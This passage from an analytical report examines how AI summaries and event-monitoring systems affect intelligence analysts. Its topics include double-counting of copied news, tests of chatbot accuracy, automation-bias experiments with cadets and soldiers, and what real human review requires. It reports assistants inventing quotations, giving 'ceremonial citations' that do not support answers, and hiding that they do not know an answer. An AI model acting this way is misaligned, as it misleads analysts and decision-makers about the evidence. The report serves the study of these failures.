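Counting copies as confirmation can make a weak claim look nearly certain. Suppose the analyst starts with even odds that the rebels were responsible, and thinks a report blaming them is three times as likely if they were as if they weren't. One such report raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Three independent reports of the same strength would each triple the odds, raising them to 27 to 1, or 96%, but three copies of one report should leave the analyst at 75%.

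Copies are common in real news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) reports that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 were near-copies of an article at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and was missing the matching copies of many articles.

They then showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, which no model could have known about beforehand, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of these claims that each model accepted as true.

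| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, accepted only slightly more claims after three copies than after one, a difference that could be due to chance. With the note, it rejected all the claims. But when the three reports were worded differently and the note described them as rewrites of one story, it still accepted 36% of the claims.

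Rewording also defeats software meant to find copies. Metales and colleagues' detector, which compares runs of words, linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original article but none of the versions rewritten by language models. If newspapers have a model rephrase agency stories, both the detector and the model that writes the summary can treat one ministry statement as several independent reports.

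These were true-or-false questions, and Google has since replaced both Gemini models, so the percentages don't describe a current summarising system. Still, the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that a capable model can discount copies if told which reports are copies. A general instruction to be wary of copies can also reduce the weight given to evidence that isn't a copy, according to *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026). Asking three models and counting their votes may not help either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models which share a family or a set of retrieved documents may supply much less independent information than three answers suggest.

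### What tests of AI assistants found in 2025

The best-known measurements come from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Copilot, Gemini (running 2.5 Flash) and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages for accuracy, sourcing, context and editorialising, and for whether opinion was distinguishable from fact.

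Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30 to 37% for the other three assistants.

Part of that gap may come from the test itself. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini often responded by crediting the broadcaster without linking to its material. The accuracy figures are a better guide for an analyst, and they were nearly the same for all four assistants, between 18 and 22%.

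Some of the failures would matter greatly in conflict analysis. One of the worst-answered questions was how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, a toll that had kept rising as reports came in. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of the answers had a significant problem. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, observed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account. Of the answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations, some of which were invented.

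A Georgian broadcaster's site had no information on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and Perplexity wrongly took this to mean that the broadcaster had reported he did not. The same error would turn silence from Dareva's radio station into a report that nothing had happened there.

The assistants refused to answer only 0.5% of all questions, and evaluators complained that the responses rarely indicated when the answer was unknown. Yle also found what it called "ceremonial citations", references that make an answer look well researched but don't support it.

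The assistants had already improved by then. For the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, even though the first round had used paid versions of some products and the second used free ones. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

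### Newer models

Chatbots have become much better at finding single facts. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. The chatbots answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages about BBC stories published that day, and got 88% right. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6%. In 2022, the best systems scored about 60% on a broadly similar test.

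However, multiple choice makes the task easier. When the researchers repeated one day's questions without the answer options, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. An analyst who types an open question doesn't provide answer options either.

More than 70% of the errors were retrieval failures, in which the chatbot found either nothing useful or a different source on the same topic with different details. Misreading the right source accounted for only about 3% of errors, and dropping a qualifier, such as "proposed", for 1.5%. Summaries probably drop qualifiers more often than this, since a question about one detail gives a model few opportunities to drop one.

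All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, scoring 79% on average compared with 89 to 91% in the other languages. When answering Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. A summary of events in a district that foreign journalists rarely visit could likewise rely on English coverage written from far away, even when better local reports exist.

The wording of the analyst's question also affects accuracy. When Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered a fact in some questions, as a user with a poor memory might, accuracy fell to between 19 and 70%, depending on the model. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. If an analyst asks why the Northern Front shelled the grain store, the model may accept that the Northern Front was the attacker even if it wasn't.

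NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, got a more encouraging result in August 2026 when they tested chatbots on falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes one question, which asked why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the falsehood. But Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the AI summaries above search results did worse. Well-known propaganda is also easier to recognise than a small mistake about a small town, because fact-checkers have usually debunked it already.

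Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* is harsher on four popular chatbots, reporting at least one factual error in about 30% of 12,542 answers, from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. Of the answers on foreign policy, 35% cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet. Forum AI is a company assessing models with its own product, and its graders were AI systems that agreed with its experts 86% of the time, so the exact percentages are quite uncertain. The finding about state outlets is easier to trust because anyone can read the citations. It also matters more to analysts, because a summary that cites a government's news agency without naming the government omits the attribution they most need.

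Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, also found omitted qualifiers when it asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable, but several models presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

### Summaries of many documents

Few recent studies compare machine-written summaries with human ones across whole sets of documents. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on five kinds of text, including sets of news articles about the same story. For each text, three people ranked one human summary and five machine-written ones without knowing which was which.

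The human summary ranked above the model's in 66 to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. People rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and for faithfulness to the source. But they rated summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude as more coherent than the human ones, so fluency is a poor sign of accuracy. The models also kept closer to the order of the source than the human writers did, and compressed it less.

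The gap in ratings is modest, and the figures combine news with very different material, such as Chinese fiction and European Union law. But human summaries still rated higher for informativeness and faithfulness when the researchers varied the prompt or had the models reason step by step or correct their own drafts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since, which might close the gap, but on this evidence people still wrote better summaries than the models in the first half of 2026.

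Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, used film reviews to test whether summaries preserve disagreement. Critics openly contradicted each other on at least one aspect of about 40% of the films. Strong models such as GPT-5 could summarise divided opinion reasonably well, but the same methods worked much less well with smaller models, whose summaries drifted towards the majority view. Results were more consistent when a separate program first combined the critics' opinions by a fixed rule and the model only put the outcome into words.

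A summary that favours the majority view is more dangerous when reports disagree about who shelled Dareva than when people disagree about a film, because the question about Dareva has a correct answer. Three of the five reports blame the rebels, but all three repeat the ministry's account.

### Whether the model becomes a co-author

In the June 2026 issue of the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Debora Pfaff of America's National Intelligence University argues that a generative model affects more than the accuracy of the text, because it becomes a co-author of the analyst's reasoning. Earlier technology, such as better sensors and faster computers, mostly gave analysts more to work with and left the reasoning to them. A generative model proposes hypotheses, condenses evidence and builds a narrative, so it helps to define the problem.

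Pfaff compares this to a colleague who shapes a discussion by setting its terms before anyone reaches a conclusion. But the model can re-enter the reasoning at every stage and on a huge scale, so analysts may spend their time judging its ideas instead of developing their own. She bases this on the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking takes place across people, tools and documents. If the theory is right, changing the tools analysts use also changes the thinking.

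The Dareva reports show how this could happen. An analyst who reads the faulty summary first will probably ask what the Northern Front gains by attacking food supplies, while one who starts with the radio report will ask who fired the shells. Both may work carefully and still write very different papers. But the argument depends on the analyst reading the summary first, because one who starts with the main reports has already framed the problem before opening it. Pfaff's article is a short research note with no experiment, so the evidence for how strongly a first answer influences people has to come from studies of reliance on machine advice.

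Her contrast with earlier technology is too sharp. The map of Nigerian kidnappings also framed a problem by creating a hot spot that could lead readers to ask what was wrong in Abuja. A written summary does go further than a map, because it can give a cause and a motive as well as a location.

Pfaff also states that "AI cannot think", and cites the answer a language model gives, if asked, that it can produce patterns but no new knowledge. A model's description of itself largely reflects its training, so it is weak evidence of what the model can do. The claim about new knowledge is also out of date. During 2026, AI models proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to settle for decades, and computers checked the proofs step by step. Current models do think, in the sense of working through a problem to a correct answer that nobody had before. Pfaff may be right if she means reasoning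 with human intuition and feeling, but that has little bearing on whether a summary leaves out the hospital's count.

Her main argument doesn't depend on the claim, since a map doesn't have to think to frame a problem. More capable models may make her worry more serious, because an analyst soon learns to distrust a tool that is often wrong but has little reason to question a framing that has been right 19 times out of 20.

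Pfaff is also concerned that models push analysts towards mainstream interpretations, but the evidence for this is mixed. Aghaebe and colleagues found that weaker models favoured mainstream interpretations, while the strongest models they tested did so much less. Liu and colleagues found that different models write in a similar style, but this doesn't show that they reach the same conclusions.

### People summarise selectively too

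Analysts have always depended on somebody's selection. A desk officer with 300 reports and an hour will read perhaps 30, probably from familiar sources, and won't list the 270 left unread. Journalists also pass on copied claims. Metales and colleagues cite research from 2008 in which most of the articles examined in British national newspapers relied wholly or mainly on news agencies or public relations material. The EBU's study had no human comparison, so it can't show whether a rushed official would have done better than 45%. The people in Liu and colleagues' study did better, but they weren't summarising to a ministry's deadline.

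Former officials disagree about how AI would affect the quality of analysis. At a conference described in NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026), Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame recalled that the lessons of the intelligence failure over Iraq included stating confidence levels and admitting gaps. She warned that speed and a bias towards recent information dominate AI models. Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, replied that AI could help with confidence levels if experts integrated it properly, but neither speaker offered measurements.

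Research on the general public gives the optimists some support. Britain's AI Security Institute studied people who used chatbots for political information around an election. Its paper, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, reports little evidence that this left them less informed. But the voters were mostly looking up public issues that many outlets cover, which is easier than working out who shelled a grain store.

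The reply's strongest point is that a model can read all 300 reports. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots which retrieved the right source almost always took the right answer from it. An agency that gives the model a complete, fixed set of reports removes the search for sources, which caused most of the errors in their test. The analyst can also ask for things that would take a colleague all afternoon, such as every report that contradicts the first sentence, or every death toll with its original source. For the Dareva reports, a capable model could probably do both in seconds and would recover the detail about the hospital's nine bodies.

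It can do this only for reports it has, so no rewording of the request will recover a broadcast that nobody collected. The analyst also has to think to ask. Rebecca Hersman of the Centre for the Governance of AI warned the same conference that AI is reluctant to reveal that it doesn't know an answer. The Dareva summary shows how that reluctance can hide a second death toll. Most people who read "multiple sources confirmed" and saw no mention of another toll would move on to the next item.

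## When analysts trust the system too much or too little

An analyst who repeats the faulty summary of the Dareva explosion trusts the software too much. A colleague who ignores a correct alert from the same system, after once having to retract a faulty summary, trusts it too little. Telling both to be more sceptical would help the analyst but make the colleague's mistake more likely.

Automation bias means accepting a system's output, or assuming nothing is wrong because it flagged nothing, despite available evidence to the contrary. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms: errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss problems the system didn't flag. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's output when it should be believed. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is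 wrong.

| | The analyst goes along with the system | The analyst overrules the system |
|---|---|---|
| The system is right | Appropriate reliance: it reports a clash near Dareva, and the analyst puts the clash in the morning brief | Algorithm aversion: it reports the clash, but the analyst leaves it out because last week's alert was a duplicate |
| The system is wrong | Automation bias by commission: it turns an article about a ten-year-old bombing into a new attack, and the analyst reports the attack. By omission: it shows nothing for a district whose radio station has closed, and the analyst reports a quiet week | Appropriate reliance: the analyst opens the article and deletes the attack, or learns that the station has closed and marks the district as unknown |

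If a system is right 95% of the time, an analyst who accepts everything unread will also be right 95% of the time. Only the cases in which the system is wrong show whether the analyst was checking, and only if the analyst had some way to find the error. An analyst who repeats a hoax that every available source supports has made a mistake, but it isn't automation bias.

Both too much and too little trust in automated systems have led to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 involving the Patriot missile system, in which three people died. An automated aid made an error, and the organisation habitually left the system on its automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example of too little trust, the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper,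 the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

### When an empty map looks calm

Errors of omission are probably the bigger danger in event monitoring, because a missed event leaves analysts no record to question, and an area with no events on the map looks peaceful.

How much a blank patch should reassure an analyst depends on how much the system usually picks up there. Suppose that past experience suggests a 20% chance of fighting in any given week. If the system then shows nothing:

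chance of fighting = (20% × share of fighting missed) ÷ (20% × share of fighting missed + 80%)

| District | Share of weeks with fighting that the system detects | Chance of fighting after a blank week |
|---|---|---|
| The capital, with many reporters | 95% | 1% |
| A rural district with few reporters | 30% | 15% |
| A district with its phones cut off | 0% | 20% |

If the system shows no events in the capital for a week, an analyst can safely move on, but a blank week in a district without phones provides no information about whether there was fighting. An analyst who learns from the capital that an absence of reports means an absence of fighting, and assumes this is true everywhere, will be badly wrong about the places where fighting is hardest to see.

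Fatigue makes over-reliance worse. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews research on people who use AI to search through text, images or video. This work is tiring, and tired users tend to look only at what the AI has highlighted. Late in a long shift, an analyst may therefore read only the flagged reports and skip the rest, which is where any event the system missed would be.

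Organisations may also be slower to notice omissions than false alerts. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. For example, people would quickly complain about a false coup alert, but might never complain that the map had left out a massacre.

Despite this, most experiments test only errors of commission, because they are easier to set up. Researchers can give people a wrong answer and count how many accept it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of doctors who examine tissue samples, describes the usual measure as how often someone abandons a correct first judgement after seeing wrong advice from the system.

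### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues used a version of this measure with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. To make the groups similar, they chose only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden. Participants gave a first answer, received advice from either "an AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In some rounds, they received no advice. The adviser was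 described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

The paper gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers. In its descriptive tables, the rate is 23% for the public and 14% for the cadets, but the rates in the text are about half as high. In the text, the public's rates are 12.1% with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice, which add up to the 23% in the table. The 12.1% therefore appears to be the number of switches after AI advice divided by all the rounds with advice of any kind. AI advice made up about half of those rounds, so doubling the figure gives the approximate rate for AI advice alone.

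| Kind of advice | Public, figure in text | Public, approximate rate | Cadets, figure in text | Cadets, approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an AI | 12.1% | 24% | 6.5% | 13% |
| From a human analyst | 11.1% | 22% | 6.1% | 12% |
| Adviser extensively tested | 11.7% | 23% | 8.5% | 17% |
| Adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 23% | 4.6% | 9% |

The cadets' pairs add up to about 13% instead of 14%, and Kahn and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it doesn't affect the comparisons within each group. Neither group distinguished much between a human adviser and an AI one. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser was well tested, while the public ignored this information.

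The cadets responded sensibly, given what they knew. But the researchers had decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the well-tested adviser was no more reliable than the other one. A "high confidence" label on an event summary could likewise mislead analysts who pay attention to such labels, if nobody has checked whether summaries with that label are more often accurate.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to get the answer right. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these rounds (143 of 1,592) and the cadets in 3.9% (20 of 516). These totals seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. A statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice predicts rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. These predicted rates are more relevant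 to an agency that wants to know how often its staff would accept a wrong answer.

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 45.1% of rounds for the public and 44.4% for the cadets, and conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. These figures are much less convincing. They count a round as aversion if the AI was right and the participant didn't switch answers. But the totals are about as large as the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so they probably include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI. A cadet who correctly answered "friendly", got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as averse to algorithms. If the AI was right in about half the rounds, participants would have shown "aversion" to roughly 90% of its correct advice, which is hard to believe. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate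 distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and, on balance, disagreed that it is more accurate than people, whereas the public agreed. But the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% right in the practice rounds compared with 52% for the public. The public did little better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The difference in how often the groups followed wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, although five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys could also have affected the comparison, as could the fact that fewer than half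 of the invited cadets took part.

The experiment is decent evidence that people with military training don't automatically defer to a machine, but its percentages don't apply to event summaries. The cadets had committed to an answer before they received any advice, and they could check the advice against a picture in seconds. An analyst who opens a summary usually has no answer yet, and checking it may mean reading five articles in two languages. Both differences would probably make analysts accept more errors than the cadets did.

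The results for the public came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study of 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, published in a journal in 2024. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding.

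If the same curve applies to analysts, the riskiest time may be soon after an introductory course, when they know what the system can do but haven't yet seen it fail. However, the evidence about the most knowledgeable people is limited. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so that group had to be defined largely by experience and familiarity. In the later comparison with the cadets, background in AI didn't significantly predict who followed wrong advice.

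### Israeli personnel who preferred human advice

*Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) found aversion to AI instead of bias towards it. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI system for choosing targets.

Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, summarised the results in the essay *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this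 is a single study with clear limitations.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Kahn and colleagues counted how often people followed wrong advice. The Israeli experiment compared responses to proposals from a machine and from human officers, and a preference for the officers doesn't show that participants trusted the machine too little. Suppose that 40 of 100 proposed strikes were justified, and that participants approved 60 when the machine proposed them and 70 when officers did. Participants would be more averse to the machine's proposals than to the officers', yet would still approve at least 20 unjustified strikes proposed by the machine.

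The experiments differ less when compared on the same measure. The cadets treated advice from people and from AI almost identically, while the Israeli personnel preferred advice from people. The most likely reason is the difference in stakes. The consequences were hypothetical in both experiments, but the cadets only had to identify aircraft in pictures, whereas the Israeli participants had to imagine killing civilians. Their aversion to AI grew with the number of civilians at risk.

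The kind of decision may also matter. Whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile is a question of fact, and the cadets could see the evidence. Whether a strike is worth the civilian deaths is partly a moral judgement, which people may not want to leave to a machine however accurate it is. Refusing a strike is also the cautious choice, while neither answer was safer in the aircraft task. The Israeli participants may also have been thinking of the public controversy over their army's use of AI in Gaza. The cadets had only seconds to decide, but time pressure is a weaker explanation, because *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that some studies found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less.

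Neither experiment shows what people do under orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that a procedure can instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A soldier who follows that procedure may repeat the algorithm's mistakes without being biased. Kahn and colleagues apply this to Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested people as targets. Early reports said operators had only seconds to review each suggestion. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably incorrect, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept.

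Most of an event analyst's decisions resemble the aircraft task more than the strike. Adding a clash to a weekly count has minor consequences, and the analyst can remove it the next day. Aversion is more likely when the system produces a grave warning, such as one of an imminent military coup, and the analyst has to decide whether to wake a minister. The evidence therefore gives some reason to expect analysts to trust routine output too much and the rare alert that matters most too little, although no experiment has compared the two in the same people.

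### Soldiers with 50 news articles

An experiment at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich comes closest to real event monitoring. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 29 soldiers half an hour to answer questions about the 2017 poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, using 50 news articles. The soldiers were master's students in intelligence, not experienced analysts, and some of the articles were in French, Russian, Arabic or Persian. About a third of the articles were useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest were irrelevant but also contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas".

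Fourteen of the soldiers could use deepCOM, a tool based on a language model. It answered questions with references to the articles, summarised each paragraph in a sentence, tagged people and places, and mapped the places. The other 15 had the same screen with an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced military analysts had set the standard for correct answers, which took them almost four hours on average.

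The soldiers with deepCOM scored 18.2 points on average, against 11.5 for the others. They also came slightly closer to the experts' ratings when they rated how likely various statements were on a five-point scale. The tool helped most with questions that had short factual answers, such as the number of people injured. On questions that needed a longer argument, the difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

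Two of the questions were trick questions to which the correct answer was "none". One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed, and the other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. DeepCOM's search answered both wrongly because it always found a passage that seemed to fit the question. In this way, a summary can report an event for which there is no evidence.

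Nitzl and colleagues don't report how many soldiers copied those wrong answers, which would have measured automation bias. Their study shows that such a tool can help people who are short of time, but not how well they notice its mistakes. The soldiers with deepCOM were no more confident in their assessments than the others, which is mildly reassuring because its fluent answers could have made them feel surer of the evidence.

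Three participants also seemed to lose trust in the automatic tags. They had planned to use them to find relevant articles, but gave up after seeing errors such as people labelled as places. Whether that was aversion or good judgement depends on how often the tags were wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people turn against an algorithm after watching it make a mistake, even if it outperforms humans overall.

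### Checking suggestions one by one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of research, discusses automation bias and cites *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment by Beck and colleagues. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves so that they could control the errors. Each participant saw ten tables with a suggested value and had to accept or reject it. The results come from the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

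The task is very similar to reviewing machine-coded event records, although the subject is unrelated to conflict. In both, a person compares one suggested value with a source and a set of written rules. The errors also have close counterparts in event data.

| Error in the suggestion | Share that participants caught | Similar error in an event record |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | 31 deaths entered as 13 |
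| A real value from the wrong year or category | About 77% | The date of the governor's visit entered as the date of the clash |
| A value that breaks the written rules | 31% | An arrest labelled as an attack on civilians |

People were good at noticing when the suggestion didn't match the page, but poor at noticing when a number on the page was the wrong kind of number, because that required understanding the rules. Trained coders should do better than 31%, since they know their codebook far better than the online workers knew the rules on emissions, but a diplomat reading a dashboard has often never seen the codebook.

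Some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. This extra work made them more willing to accept suggestions, whether right or wrong. They missed more errors, which the paper's abstract presents as harmful, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other participants. A bonus for the best performers made no difference.

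Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured. Sceptical participants were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. More than half of the suggestions were wrong, which favoured sceptics, so the result does not show that agencies should hire them.

How sceptical an analyst should be depends on how accurate the system is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sceptical analyst catches 80% of the system's errors but spoils 10% of its correct records, while a more trusting one catches 60% and spoils 5%. In a set of 1,000 records, if four in seven are wrong, the sceptical analyst leaves 157 mistakes and the trusting one leaves 250. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptical analyst leaves 105 and the trusting one leaves 68.

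### Experts doing their own work

Online workers may also have less reason to care about the answer than an analyst whose name is on the brief. Ziadeh and Knoche considered this when trying to explain why studies of automation bias disagree. They counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Of the nine, five had recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, and two had tested people with relevant expertise on tasks that weren't part of their work.

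The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real jobs. Three such studies found some bias, and the only four studies that found none were also of this kind. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier research came from participants who had no incentive to check the AI's advice properly.

This is a good reason not to apply results from online workers directly to intelligence staff. But the comparison is based on a handful of studies that also differed in other ways, and the counts are inconsistent, since the list of nine includes one study twice and the breakdown comes to ten. Many of the experts were also in medicine, where a doctor can look at the patient's scan, while an event analyst often can't look at the event. Expertise in one country may not help much with another, and systems that monitor the whole world are most useful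 for places that nobody on the team knows well.

### Why a better system's errors are harder to catch

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This follows from how people decide what to check, even though a better system makes fewer mistakes itself.

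If checking a record against the original report takes three minutes, an analyst will find an error after about 15 minutes when one record in five is wrong, but only after about ten hours when one in 200 is. An analyst who finds four errors in a week of checking will reasonably conclude that the time is better spent elsewhere. The analyst then reads less closely or stops checking, and misses the next error.

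A better system is also likely to eliminate obvious slips before subtle misreadings, so the errors that remain are harder to catch. Suppose that in a month an old system gets 100 digits wrong and breaks 100 rules. Reviewers who catch 82% of the wrong digits and 31% of the broken rules, the rates in Beck and colleagues' figures, will find 113 of the 200 errors, or 57%. If a new system makes no digit errors and breaks the rules only 20 times, the same reviewers, paying just as much attention, will find about six errors, or 31%.

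The new system is still much better, because it leaves 14 undetected errors instead of 87, and it would leave only 20 even if nobody checked it. An agency shouldn't choose a worse system to keep its staff alert. But the human check does get worse, and that matters if the agency has come to rely on the system for more serious decisions because of its good record, while still counting on a person to catch the rare disaster.

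Experience doesn't always change trust so quickly. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all correct or all incorrect, and this had no clear effect on how people handled the next seven. Three examples may be too few. Analysts use the same system for months, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, few studies follow people over long periods.

Too many errors can make people trust a system too little. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, which means neglecting a system that could help. When only 16% of alerts are correct, as in the earlier example of a system looking for rare attacks, an analyst will learn to dismiss them, including the correct ones. The same analyst may still trust the system too much when it shows nothing, reading a blank area as calm because a system that raises so many false alarms seems unlikely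 to miss much.

### Analysts reading event summaries

No published experiment appears to have tested whether professional analysts notice errors and omissions in machine-written summaries of events. The closest studies are small or concern something else. *SmartBook* (2023), which describes a system that drafts situation reports for intelligence analysts, recruited ten military personnel with one to ten years' experience writing intelligence reports, as well as people who had served on Canadian government boards. Ten people can give detailed feedback on whether a draft is useful, but they are too few to show how often analysts would accept a wrong one, because even if the true rate were 10%, none of the ten or three of them could easily do so.

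Research on ordinary readers suggests that summaries discourage checking. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of product reviews, cites evidence that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click the links that follow. *Trusting the Tool* mentions recent work in which people who received fluent help from a language model felt they understood the subject well but learned the least. Analysts have professional reasons to open the sources, so the effect on them may be weaker.

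Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving analysts a set of reports and a summary, and asking for a short brief within a realistic deadline. Some summaries would contain an invented claim and others would omit a real event, but most would have to be correct, because people who encounter an error in every second case soon start looking for them. The researchers would then count how many briefs repeated the invented claim and how many left out the missing event. None of the experiments described here did the second count, so it is unknown how often analysts overlook an event that the summary omits, which is the most worrying error in event monitoring.

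## What "human in the loop" requires

Agencies usually answer worries about over-reliance by promising to keep a person in the loop, but this can mean very different arrangements. With a human in the loop, nothing proceeds until a person decides. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under full automation, nobody can intervene before the output takes effect. Nominal review looks like a human in the loop because a person approves every item, but that person lacks the time, evidence or authority to change the result.

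One system can contain all of these. Suppose a foreign ministry monitors the country around the invented town of Dareva.

| Step | What happens | Kind of involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | A program turns reports into event records and stores them | Full automation |
| Alerts | The system sends an alert when a count passes a threshold, and a duty officer can cancel it | Human on the loop |
| Daily map | An officer has to approve 1,200 records before the map goes out, and approves them all with one click | Nominal review |
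| Weekly report | Nothing reaches the minister until an analyst has read the main sources, corrected the draft and signed it | Human in the loop |

The ministry can truthfully tell parliament that an analyst signs every report, even though any count of clashes in those reports comes from records that nobody read. The duty officer may also offer little protection. If an alert reaches the minister's phone within a minute and the officer needs three minutes to open the reports behind it, the officer can only send a correction.

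Nominal review is hard to recognise from outside because it leaves the same paperwork as real review. The number of rejections is a rough guide. If earlier checks found that 5% of records were wrong, a careful reviewer of 1,200 records should reject about 60. An officer who rejects none is almost certainly not reading them.

### The argument for human review

Written out in full, the argument that a person's review makes the output safe has five premises:

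1. The reviewer sees the evidence.
2. The reviewer has time to examine it.
3. The reviewer knows something that didn't come from the system.
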